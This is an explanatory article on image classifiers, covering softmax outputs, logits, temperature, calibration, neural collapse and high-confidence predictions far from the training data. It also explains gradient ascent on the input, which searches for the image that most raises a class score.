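# Softmax classifier outputs, and finding the input that most strongly drives a class score

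## What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes, such as "cat" or "house". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose constants were adjusted during training to fit labeled examples. The last step produces one number per class, the class score, and a function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers can also keep the trained network fixed and search for a picture that gives one chosen class a very high score. The resulting picture is called a class visualization, and since the early 2010s researchers have used such pictures to study what a network has learned about a class.

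### From pixels to scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. Most classifiers take pictures of one fixed size. *Growing to See* (2026) follows a common procedure, resizing each photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then cutting a 224 × 224 pixel square from the middle. The network's entire input is then 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

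A network consists of layers of units. A unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight (a constant specific to that connection), adds the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most popular nonlinear function of the time. It computes max(0, z), where z is the total, so positive totals pass through unchanged and negative totals become zero.

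Without that small kink, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels, which makes a poor classifier. LeCun and colleagues illustrate why with Samoyeds, a white, wolf-like breed of dog. Photographs of two Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ in nearly every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position against similar backgrounds can look almost identical pixel by pixel. A useful classifier has to group the two Samoyeds together and separate the Samoyed from the wolf, which many layers in sequence can do. In a typical network, the first layer's activations mark edges at particular places and angles, the second layer's mark small arrangements of edges, and later layers respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects. The network learns these stages during training.

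For each class, the last layer computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. LeCun and colleagues report the scores one network gave a photograph of a Samoyed: 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" (a small spaniel), 2.7 for "Pomeranian", 1.0 for "Arctic fox" and 0.4 for "white wolf". The scores do not add up to a fixed total, and animals that look like a Samoyed also get positive scores.

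### Training on labeled photographs

The weights start out as random numbers, so an untrained network's scores are useless. LeCun and colleagues describe how to train a network to classify pictures of houses, cars, people and pets. Researchers collect a large set of pictures of all four and label each with its category. The computer runs a picture through the network and compares the four scores with the desired pattern, in which the right category has the highest score. It calculates the error, a single number that measures the mismatch, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In practice, the computer averages over a small batch of pictures before each change, which is called stochastic gradient descent, and repeats the process until the average error stops falling. Researchers then test the network on pictures not used in training.

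Most research on class visualization uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became the standard, which has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training photographs. The organizers searched for each class name on image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to check every candidate against a definition of the class. They kept a photograph only if a convincing majority approved it. Harder classes needed more votes, so "Burmese cat" might take five voters and "cat" far fewer. When the organizers checked 1,500 of the test photographs by hand, they found 5 wrong labels.

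Two features of this collection affect what researchers have found with it. Each photograph has exactly one label, however many things it shows, so anything that regularly appears beside an object can help a network reduce its error. The classes are also narrow. They include 120 breeds of dog, and "tabby", "tiger cat", "Persian cat", "Siamese cat" and "Egyptian cat", but no "cat" and no "house". Training a classifier to produce a "cat" score requires photographs with that label, but the arithmetic is the same.

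Classifiers are usually judged by accuracy, the share of validation photographs for which the correct class gets the highest score. *MAPS* (2026), a study of 20 vision networks, reports accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet, 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, to beat earlier results by a wide margin in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet is weak by today's standards, but so many of the well-known class visualizations come from it that it still matters here. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, takes most of its examples from a version of AlexNet.

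Researchers now often train a network on other data or on unlabeled images, then freeze its weights and fit one new last layer to the ImageNet labels. *Growing to See* uses this test, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on it, a record at the time. So one weighted sum per class is enough to separate most of the 1,000 classes if the earlier layers produce good activations, and getting them to do so is almost all of the difficulty.

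### The gradient and back-propagation

To adjust the weights so that the error falls, the computer has to work out how quickly the error would rise or fall if it slightly increased each of perhaps 60 million weights. The list of these rates is the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. The computer can also calculate the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels.

For example, suppose a toy network has two pixels, one unit and one score. The pixels hold 0.5 and 0.2, and the unit's weights are 2 and −1, so its total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The ReLU leaves this total unchanged because it is positive. The last layer multiplies this activation by 3, so the score is 2.4.

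We can find each pixel's effect on the score by working backwards from the score. A tiny rise in the activation raises the score by three times as much. A tiny rise in the total raises the activation by the same amount, and a tiny rise in the first pixel raises the total by twice as much. Multiplying these rates gives the first pixel's effect on the score, 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. Raising the first pixel from 0.5 to 0.51, for example, raises the score by 6 × 0.01, to 2.46. For the second pixel, the product is 3 × 1 × (−1) = −3, so brightening that pixel lowers the score.

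The same backward pass gives the derivatives for the weights. The total rises with the first weight at a rate equal to the first pixel's value, 0.5, so the derivative of the score with respect to that weight is 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the total had been negative, the ReLU would have output zero, its derivative (the middle factor) would also have been 0, and no slight change to either pixel or either weight would have changed the score.

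Back-propagation applies this procedure to the whole network. The computer runs the picture forward through the network and keeps the activations. Then it moves down from the output one layer at a time, multiplying rates and adding the contributions wherever several paths lead from the same unit to the output. Because each layer reuses the results of the layer above, one backward pass yields the whole gradient. Without back-propagation, measuring the effect of every pixel value would mean changing each one slightly and rerunning the network 150,528 times.

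Training uses only the part of the result that concerns the weights. But the backward pass can go on to the bottom of the network, where the pixels enter, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, put that part to use. They began with the simplest possible classifier, in which a class score is just a weighted sum of pixels. There the effect of a pixel is its weight, and it is the same for every picture. In a deep network the effect depends on the picture, because a different picture leaves different ReLUs at zero. Close to any one picture x, though, the score s still behaves almost like a weighted sum:

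s(x + d) ≈ s(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + g₁₅₀₅₂₈d₁₅₀₅₂₈

Here d is a small change to the picture, with one entry for each pixel value, and g is the gradient of the score at x. The approximation gets worse as d grows. Changing a picture substantially therefore requires taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

If every unit in the first layer had its own weight for every pixel value, a layer of 4,096 units would need more than 616 million weights. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet avoid this by connecting each unit to only a small patch of the picture and sharing weights between units at different positions. This sharing lets a detector for, say, a vertical edge work everywhere in the picture. A set of 64 such detectors, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, needs 1,728 weights.

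Researchers are still working out how much each of the two restrictions contributes. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated this exactly for a small model network that learns to imitate another one. When the input positions were statistically independent, sharing weights across P positions made learning P times faster. The advantage shrank when the positions were correlated, as neighboring parts of photographs are. With the learning rate tuned to the length of training, the network without sharing had the lower error early on, and the convolutional network had the lower error later. The inputs were random numbers rather than photographs, so these factors may not carry over to ImageNet.

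A vision transformer drops most of these restrictions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into square patches and treated them as a sequence, the way a language model treats words. Self-attention lets every patch draw information from every other patch, from the first layer on. Because these networks have less knowledge of pictures built in, they depend more on large training sets, but with enough data they matched or beat the convolutional networks of the day. Both kinds of network end in a layer of class scores, and back-propagation runs from those scores to the pixels.

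### Discriminative and generative models

An image classifier trained on labels is a discriminative model, which means it learns only which label fits a given picture. A generative model learns which pictures are likely to occur. Nguyen and colleagues relate the two with the equation p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where x is a picture and y a label. The classifier computes p(y|x), the probability of the label given the picture, but not p(x), the probability of the picture itself.

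Suppose a classifier had only two classes, "banana" and "fire engine". It could get nearly every photograph right by comparing the amounts of yellow and red, so training would do little to teach it the shape of a banana. A plain yellow square would get a high "banana" score, whereas a generative model of banana photographs would rate the square as very improbable, since hardly any photograph looks like that. With 1,000 classes, color alone is not enough, and the network has to learn much more. But the training error still depends only on how well it tells the classes apart in the training photographs, which are a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. If each of the 150,528 input numbers can have 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures look like static, and training on labeled photographs does not directly set their scores.

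### The question

Researchers now look for the inputs that most strongly activate a classifier, much as neuroscientists did with brain cells. Nguyen and colleagues recount that in the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images on a screen while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain angle. They had to try one image after another. With an artificial network, researchers can hold the weights fixed and use back-propagation to find how to change every pixel at once to raise the score for a class such as "cat", searching for the input that raises it most. Simonyan and colleagues used the same gradient for the narrower purpose of computing a saliency map, which shows which pixels of one given photograph mattered most to its score.

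## From activations to logits and probabilities

Each class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below the last one, the penultimate activations, written h. The weights for class c form its class weight vector, w_c, and the last layer usually adds one constant per class, the bias b_c. The raw score, or logit, is

z_c = w_c·h + b_c

where the dot stands for the weighted sum. Softmax then computes the probabilities as

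p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and it is always positive. The denominator sums over all the classes, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a toy network has three penultimate activations, for fur, straight edges and windows, and a photograph gives them the values 2, 1 and 0. The classes are cat, dog and house, and there are no biases. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of penultimate activations, and few of them can be described in one word.

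| Class | Weights (fur, straight edges, windows) | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, −1, 0 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.615 |
| Dog | 1.5, −0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.373 |
| House | −1, 1, 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.011 |

The cat logit is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3. The exponentials of all the logits add up to 32.64, so the cat probability is e³ / 32.64 = 20.09 / 32.64 = 0.615. The dog class is close behind because its weights are similar to the cat's.

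### Shifting and scaling the logits

Adding 5 to every logit gives 8, 7.5 and 4. This multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(5), about 148, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay at 0.615, 0.373 and 0.011. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a picture that scored high on every class could produce the same probabilities as one that scored low on every class.

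Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. If the activations triple to 6, 3 and 0, the logits become 9, 7.5 and −3, and the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.82. Multiplying the original activations by ten raises it above 0.99. The picture now has more fur and more straight edges in the same proportions, but no new kind of evidence, such as whiskers, that would help to tell a cat from a dog. A search for the input that most raises the cat score can therefore increase the score by adding more of the features that already count toward "cat".

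### Temperature

Engineers often divide all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a certain state, with negative energies in place of logits. In the toy example, a temperature of 1/3 has the same effect as tripling the activations. A temperature of 2 gives cat 0.52, dog 0.41 and house 0.07. As T grows, all three probabilities approach 1/3, and as T falls toward zero, the probability of the class with the highest logit approaches 1.

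Changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property. They also showed that raising the temperature always raises the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, so the classifier becomes less confident. Of all the distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is the closest to the original.

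### Logits as log-odds

Dividing the probability of one class by that of another cancels the denominators, which leaves p_c / p_k = exp(z_c − z_k). Taking logarithms gives

z_c − z_k = log(p_c / p_k)

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. The cat logit is 0.5 higher than the dog logit, so the ratio of their probabilities, 0.615 / 0.373, is exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Adding more classes would lower both probabilities but not change their ratio.

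The difference between the cat and dog logits can also be split by activation. Subtracting the dog weights from the cat weights leaves 0.5 for fur, −0.5 for straight edges and 0 for windows. Fur adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the difference, and straight edges subtract 0.5. Fur raises both logits, but only the difference between its cat and dog weights helps separate the two classes.

Bayes' rule explains what the odds consist of. The probability of class c given a picture x is P(c|x) = P(x|c) P(c) / P(x), where P(x|c) is the probability of that picture among pictures of class c, and P(c) is how common the class is. P(x) cancels when we compare two classes. If the classifier's probabilities are right, then

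z_c − z_k = log [P(x|c) / P(x|k)] + log [P(c) / P(k)]

The term with the pictures is the evidence, and the term with the class frequencies is the prior. If the toy network had learned from twice as many cats as dogs, the prior would contribute log 2, or 0.69, to cat's lead over dog. The whole lead is only 0.5, so the evidence would be −0.19, and the photograph itself would slightly favor dog.

ImageNet's classes are close to balanced, with 732 to 1,300 training photographs each, so the prior can contribute at most log(1,300 / 732), about 0.57, to the difference between any two logits. The prior matters much more in unbalanced datasets. The usual correction subtracts the log of each class's frequency from its logit. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to a deliberately unbalanced version of CIFAR-100,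 a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy on the hardest classes rose from 5.4% to 15.6%, while accuracy on the easiest fell from 69.6% to 66.9%.

Even with the prior removed, the evidence for one class over another is only the ratio of the input's probabilities in the two classes. An input that maximizes the difference between the two logits maximizes that ratio, however improbable the input is in both classes, so a plain yellow square can get a high "banana" score.

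### What the training error does to the logits

The error that training reduces is nearly always the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. If the toy photograph shows a cat, the error is −log 0.615 = 0.49. If it shows a dog, the error is −log 0.373 = 0.99. Substituting the softmax formula gives

L = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

In the derivative of the loss with respect to one logit z_c, the logarithm of the sum contributes exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_c. The term −z_y contributes −1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The derivative is therefore p_c − y_c, the predicted probability minus the target probability, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others.

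If the label is "cat", the gradient for the cat, dog and house logits is −0.3846, 0.3733 and 0.0113. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the cat logit, lowers the dog logit almost as much and barely changes the house logit, which was already low. The derivative for the weights w_c is the logit gradient times the activations, (p_c − y_c)h. With a step size of 0.1, the cat weights for fur and straight edges move from 2 and −1 to about 2.08 and −0.96, and the dog weights from 1.5 and −0.5 to about 1.43 and −0.54. On the same photograph, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.615 to about 0.70. The cat weight for straight edges also rises because this photograph of a cat contains some straight edges.

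The entries of p − y add up to zero because the probabilities and the targets each add up to 1. A gradient step therefore leaves the sum of the class weight vectors unchanged. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, trace this to the invariance of softmax. Adding the same vector to every w_c shifts all the logits equally and changes no probability, so the gradient of the error has no component in that direction.

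Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient steps for different classes cancel when the weights are summed across classes, so weight decay shrinks that sum exponentially toward zero. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.005, the sum halves about every 1,400 steps, and with a weight decay of 0.0001 it takes 50 times as long. Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, for 100 passes through a reduced version of ImageNet, and the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly. The prediction need not hold as closely with Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so the steps for different classes no longer have to cancel.

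Once the sum of the class weight vectors has decayed to zero, the logits also average to zero (apart from the biases), and each logit measures its class against the average class. This changes which input a search for a high logit would find. In the toy network, the average class weight vector is (0.83, −0.17, 0.67). Subtracting it from all three classes gives logits of 1.5, 1 and −2.5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged for every photograph. The cat's weight for windows, however, falls from 0 to −0.67. Adding windows to the picture, which had no effect on the cat logit before, now lowers it, so the input with the highest cat logit has no windows.

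### Neural collapse

Late in training, the class weight vectors can settle into a much stricter arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers long after they had got almost every training image right. They trained 480 models, using three kinds of convolutional network on seven datasets with a range of step sizes. Every dataset had the same number of images in each class, and the networks saw the images without the random crops and flips that are common in practice. As training went on, they observed the following:

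- The penultimate activations of all the images in a class bunched up around the average for that class.
- The class averages, measured from the average over all images, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to −1/(C − 1). That is 120 degrees for 3 classes, 96 degrees for 10, and barely more than a right angle for 1,000.
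- Each class weight vector lined up with the average of its own class.
- The network's answer came to match a very simple rule, which is to pick the class whose average is nearest to h.

They named this neural collapse. They also proved that, when the last layer fits the training data optimally, the alignment of the weights and the nearest-average rule both follow from the bunching of the activations and the even spacing of the averages.

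If collapse were complete, the cat logit would rise as the activations h moved away from the overall average in the direction of the average for cat photographs. The distance to the cat average is smallest when h equals that average, but the logit keeps rising as h moves further in the same direction, beyond the activations of any real cat photograph. So the nearest-average rule and the logit assign a given picture to the same class, but they differ on which picture is the best example of a cat.

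Collapse is also far from complete in the kind of classifier used for most class visualizations. On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found class weight vectors of nearly equal length, but not at equal angles. They report that the typical spread of a class around its average was about 0.33 times the length of that average. With the same training recipe on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the figure was 0.00075. Harder tasks leave more variation within each class, and standard training stops early and alters the images at random, which works against collapse. The spread also tends to be larger for the classes that the network gets wrong most often.

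*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the bunching of activations in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and a language model on two text datasets, and reports no strong evidence of collapse within a normal number of training steps. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that activations do not collapse for test images as they do for training images, and that more collapse on the training images can go with worse results on new ones. There was already a hint of this in the original measurements. Test accuracy rose during the extra training in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, but two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, including a DenseNet whose accuracy fell from 65.04% to 62.38%.

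The theory in *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) assumes balanced classes and at least C − 1 penultimate activations for C classes, because the evenly spaced arrangement needs that many dimensions. According to *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), several rare classes can end up at a single point when classes are unbalanced. *CÆNL* (2026) reviews proofs that in some idealized deep networks, a different arrangement in fewer dimensions has a lower training error than collapse. For certain ResNets and transformers, though, the best solution is approximately collapsed and gets closer to full collapse as depth increases.

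For an ImageNet classifier, it is safer to interpret w_c as a direction that separates class c from the other classes than as a description of the average member of class c.

### Calibration

A softmax classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class. The classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. Whether a confidence of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being right is an empirical question.

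Researchers usually use the expected calibration error to measure how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.58. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

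Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They explained that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the cross-entropy by scaling up its logits. In the toy example, tripling the activations cuts the cross-entropy on a cat photograph from 0.49 to 0.20 without changing the answer. Guo and colleagues saw this effect late in training, when the ResNet's cross-entropy on test images got worse even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

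Their remedy was temperature scaling, which keeps the network fixed and chooses the single T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labeled images held out from training. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test probability forecasts. They also warn that if the network classifies every held-out image correctly, the best temperature is zero, and the classifier then assigns probability 1 to its top class for every input.

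*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer families of networks and found that vision transformers were much better calibrated than their predecessors. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three later designs on ImageNet and found that all three were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had 86.2% accuracy but a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner did not establish why the newer networks are underconfident, but they list design, larger training sets and heavier regularization as possible causes.

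Temperature scaling works only for images like those used to fit it. Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other damage, at five levels of severity. For EVA, a transformer, temperature scaling raised the calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels. The ranking of the designs also changed on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers.

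Calibration depends on both the classifier and the population of images it is measured on. A search for an image with a high "cat" probability does not sample from that population, so a good calibration score is no reason to believe the probability it finds.

### High confidence far from the training data

Confidence can be meaningless in networks made of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling (which takes the average or maximum over neighboring units). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input to such a network is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1.

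ReLUs divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are exactly weighted sums of the pixels plus constants. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Scaling up an input moves it along a straight line, so it eventually stays in one region. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit. Its softmax probability therefore approaches 1, as happened when the toy activations grew tenfold. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this.

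Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to valid images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence within the allowed range. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Its average confidence was 0.95 on test photographs of those classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on blurred random noise. They then searched near each noise image for the input that gave the highest confidence, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average confidence reached 1.00. The resulting images still looked like noise. Inputs like these, which people cannot recognize but a classifier labels with near certainty, are called fooling images.

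Training can reduce the problem on the kinds of input it covers. Hein and colleagues trained a second network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images, including the most confident images a search could find near them. Average confidence on noise found by such a search fell to 0.11, and the error rate on ordinary photographs did not rise. But on photographs from the CIFAR-100 classes, which the network had not been trained to recognize, average confidence was 0.76 with or without this training. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the softmax. In ReLU networks, this class provably comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

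Logits sometimes contain information that the probabilities lose. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two CIFAR-100 images that a ResNet classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. One prediction was correct, but for the other image the ResNet ranked the correct label 27th. The logarithm of the softmax denominator, Σ_k exp(z_k), was 32.49 for the correctly classified image and 14.08 for the other. Softmax divides by this denominator, so the probabilities don't retain its size. Across the whole test set, the logarithm tended to be lower the further down the ranking the correct label was.

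## Searching for the image that raises a class score

To make a class visualization, researchers start from some image and change its pixels in many small steps, each of which raises the score of one class. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. This procedure is gradient ascent on the input, also known as activation maximization, and it goes as follows:

1. Choose a class c and a number to raise, usually the logit z_c.
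2. Choose a starting image x. Random noise is common, and some researchers start from an average of training photographs.
3. Run x through the network, then run back-propagation from z_c down to the pixels. The result is the gradient g, which has one entry for each pixel value.
4. Replace x with x + εg, where ε is a small positive number, the step size.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the score stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps.

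A small change of a given length raises the score most when it is in the direction of the gradient g. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the gradient was (6, −3). With a step size of 0.01, the pixels move from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.56 and 0.17, and the score rises from 2.4 to 2.85. A real network needs many more steps, with a new gradient at each one. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps for each image.

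### From hidden units to named classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Their networks had learned from images without labels, so no unit stood for a class. The researchers instead searched for the images that most activated single units in the middle layers, maximizing each unit's total input before the nonlinear function was applied.

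Making an image more intense can raise such a total without limit. To prevent this, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They did not keep each pixel within the valid range, because doing so gave worse results on handwritten digits.

They tested the method on networks trained on 2.5 million images of digits (28 × 28 pixels) and on 100,000 small patches of photographs (12 × 12 pixels). For each unit, they ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most of the nine runs ended at roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. This surprised them, since the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels. The patterns for some third-layer units resembled digits in networks trained on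 digits, and corners in networks trained on photographs. The pattern found for one unit mostly did not activate the others. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer settled on a single pattern, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the search to full-sized photographs four years later. Their network had five convolutional layers and had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its top answer was right for 60.3% of the validation images. Because the last layer has one unit for each named class, Simonyan and colleagues knew in advance which unit to maximize for "goose" or "lemon". They searched for the image I that maximizes

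S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit of class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is a positive constant that sets how heavily the search penalizes intense pixels. The penalty is a simple image prior.

Simonyan and colleagues began the search from an image of zeros. The network had learned from photographs with the average training photograph subtracted, so an image of zeros represented that average, and the penalty applied to every departure from it. They added the average back at the end. For several classes, people can make out the object in the resulting image, often with different aspects of its appearance mixed together. Simonyan and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure how recognizable they were. Nguyen and colleagues note that a "bell pepper" image made with a simple penalty may contain several scattered pieces of glossy green skin but no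 whole pepper.

### The exact answer for a weighted sum

If the class score were just a weighted sum of the inputs, no search would be necessary. The objective would be w_c·x + b_c − λ‖x‖², and its gradient is w_c − 2λx. Setting the gradient to zero gives

x = w_c / (2λ)

The best input is the class weight vector itself, rescaled. The bias b_c has no effect on it.

In the toy network from the last section, we can treat the three activations (fur, straight edges and windows) as the pixels and let them be negative, with a negative value meaning less of something than average. The cat weights are 2, −1 and 0, so with λ = 0.25 the best input is (4, −2, 0). Its cat logit is 10 and its penalty is 5. Gradient ascent from (0, 0, 0) with a step size of 1 passes through (2, −1, 0), (3, −1.5, 0) and (3.5, −1.75, 0), halving the remaining distance each time. Windows stay at zero because changing them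 would increase the penalty without affecting the cat logit.

λ affects the size of the best input but not its direction. Fixing the norm, as in Erhan and colleagues' method, also gives an input in the direction of w_c, and a norm of 4.47 gives the same input as before. Without the λ penalty or a fixed norm, there is no best input, because doubling x doubles the score.

### Why a deep network has no such formula

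For a deep network, setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives x = g(x) / (2λ), where g(x) is the gradient of the score at x. This has the same form as the formula for a weighted sum, except that the right-hand side depends on x, the image we are trying to find.

Inside each region of a ReLU network, as the last section explained, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If the weights a_R of region R applied everywhere, the best image would be a_R / (2λ). If that point lies inside R, it is a local optimum, which means that no small change improves on it. If it lies outside, the search crosses into a neighboring region and continues with different weights. Finding the best image overall would mean checking every region, and a network with millions of ReLUs has far too many.

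Suppose a score depends on a single pixel x through two ReLUs, s(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −2x), and λ is again 0.25. For positive x, the objective is x − 0.25x², which peaks at x = 2 with a value of 1. For negative x, it is −2x − 0.25x², which peaks at x = −4 with a value of 4. A search that starts at 0.1 climbs to 2 and stops there, although the other peak is four times as high.

Nguyen and colleagues report that searches starting from different random images often end with similar pictures. There may still be images with higher scores, or other kinds of image that also score highly. For example, a network that recognizes dogs should respond both to close-ups of faces and to dogs seen from the side, but searches from random images may all lead to faces.

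### Searching or collecting photographs

A simpler way to find out what raises a class score is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that score highest. This is also no slower. At 1,000 steps per image, optimizing an image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes takes a million forward passes and a million backward passes. Running the 1,281,167 training photographs through the network takes one forward pass each and ranks them for every class at once.

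Erhan and colleagues gave several reasons to search for an image instead of collecting photographs that score highly. Someone who collects photographs has to decide how many to keep and then work out what they have in common, and perhaps only part of each photograph contributed to its score. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch. From the photograph alone, one cannot tell whether the bird or the branch caused the response.

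*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues generally that a search separates the things that cause a high activation from those that merely accompany the causes. Suppose the twenty photographs with the highest "cat" scores all show cats on sofas. The photographs alone do not show whether the sofas raise the score. If sofas do not affect the score, the gradient does not favor sofa patterns, so the search will not tend to add them. If the network has learned to count sofas as evidence for cats, which can happen when each training photograph has only one label, the search will tend to draw sofas.

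The argument is partly sound, because the search changes the pixels directly and everything it adds had some positive effect on the score when it was added. But that effect occurred in the search's intermediate images, which can be very unlike photographs. A pattern that raises the score in those images may have little effect on the score of a real cat photograph. The search also returns one extreme example, whereas a collection of photographs can show everything from weak to strong activation.

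The two methods can be used to check each other. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because the image found by the search had eyes and downward curves. When they searched for several images at once and required them to differ, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this and included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

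### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit because a search can raise the probability of a class simply by lowering the logits of the other classes. To compare the two objectives, we can work out the gradient of the log-probability. As the last section showed, log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k), and the logarithm of the sum rises with each logit z_k at the rate p_k. Therefore

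∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_k p_k∇z_k

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, or to any layer in between. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals Σ_k p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k), the average difference between the gradient of class c's score and that of each class, weighted by the class probabilities.

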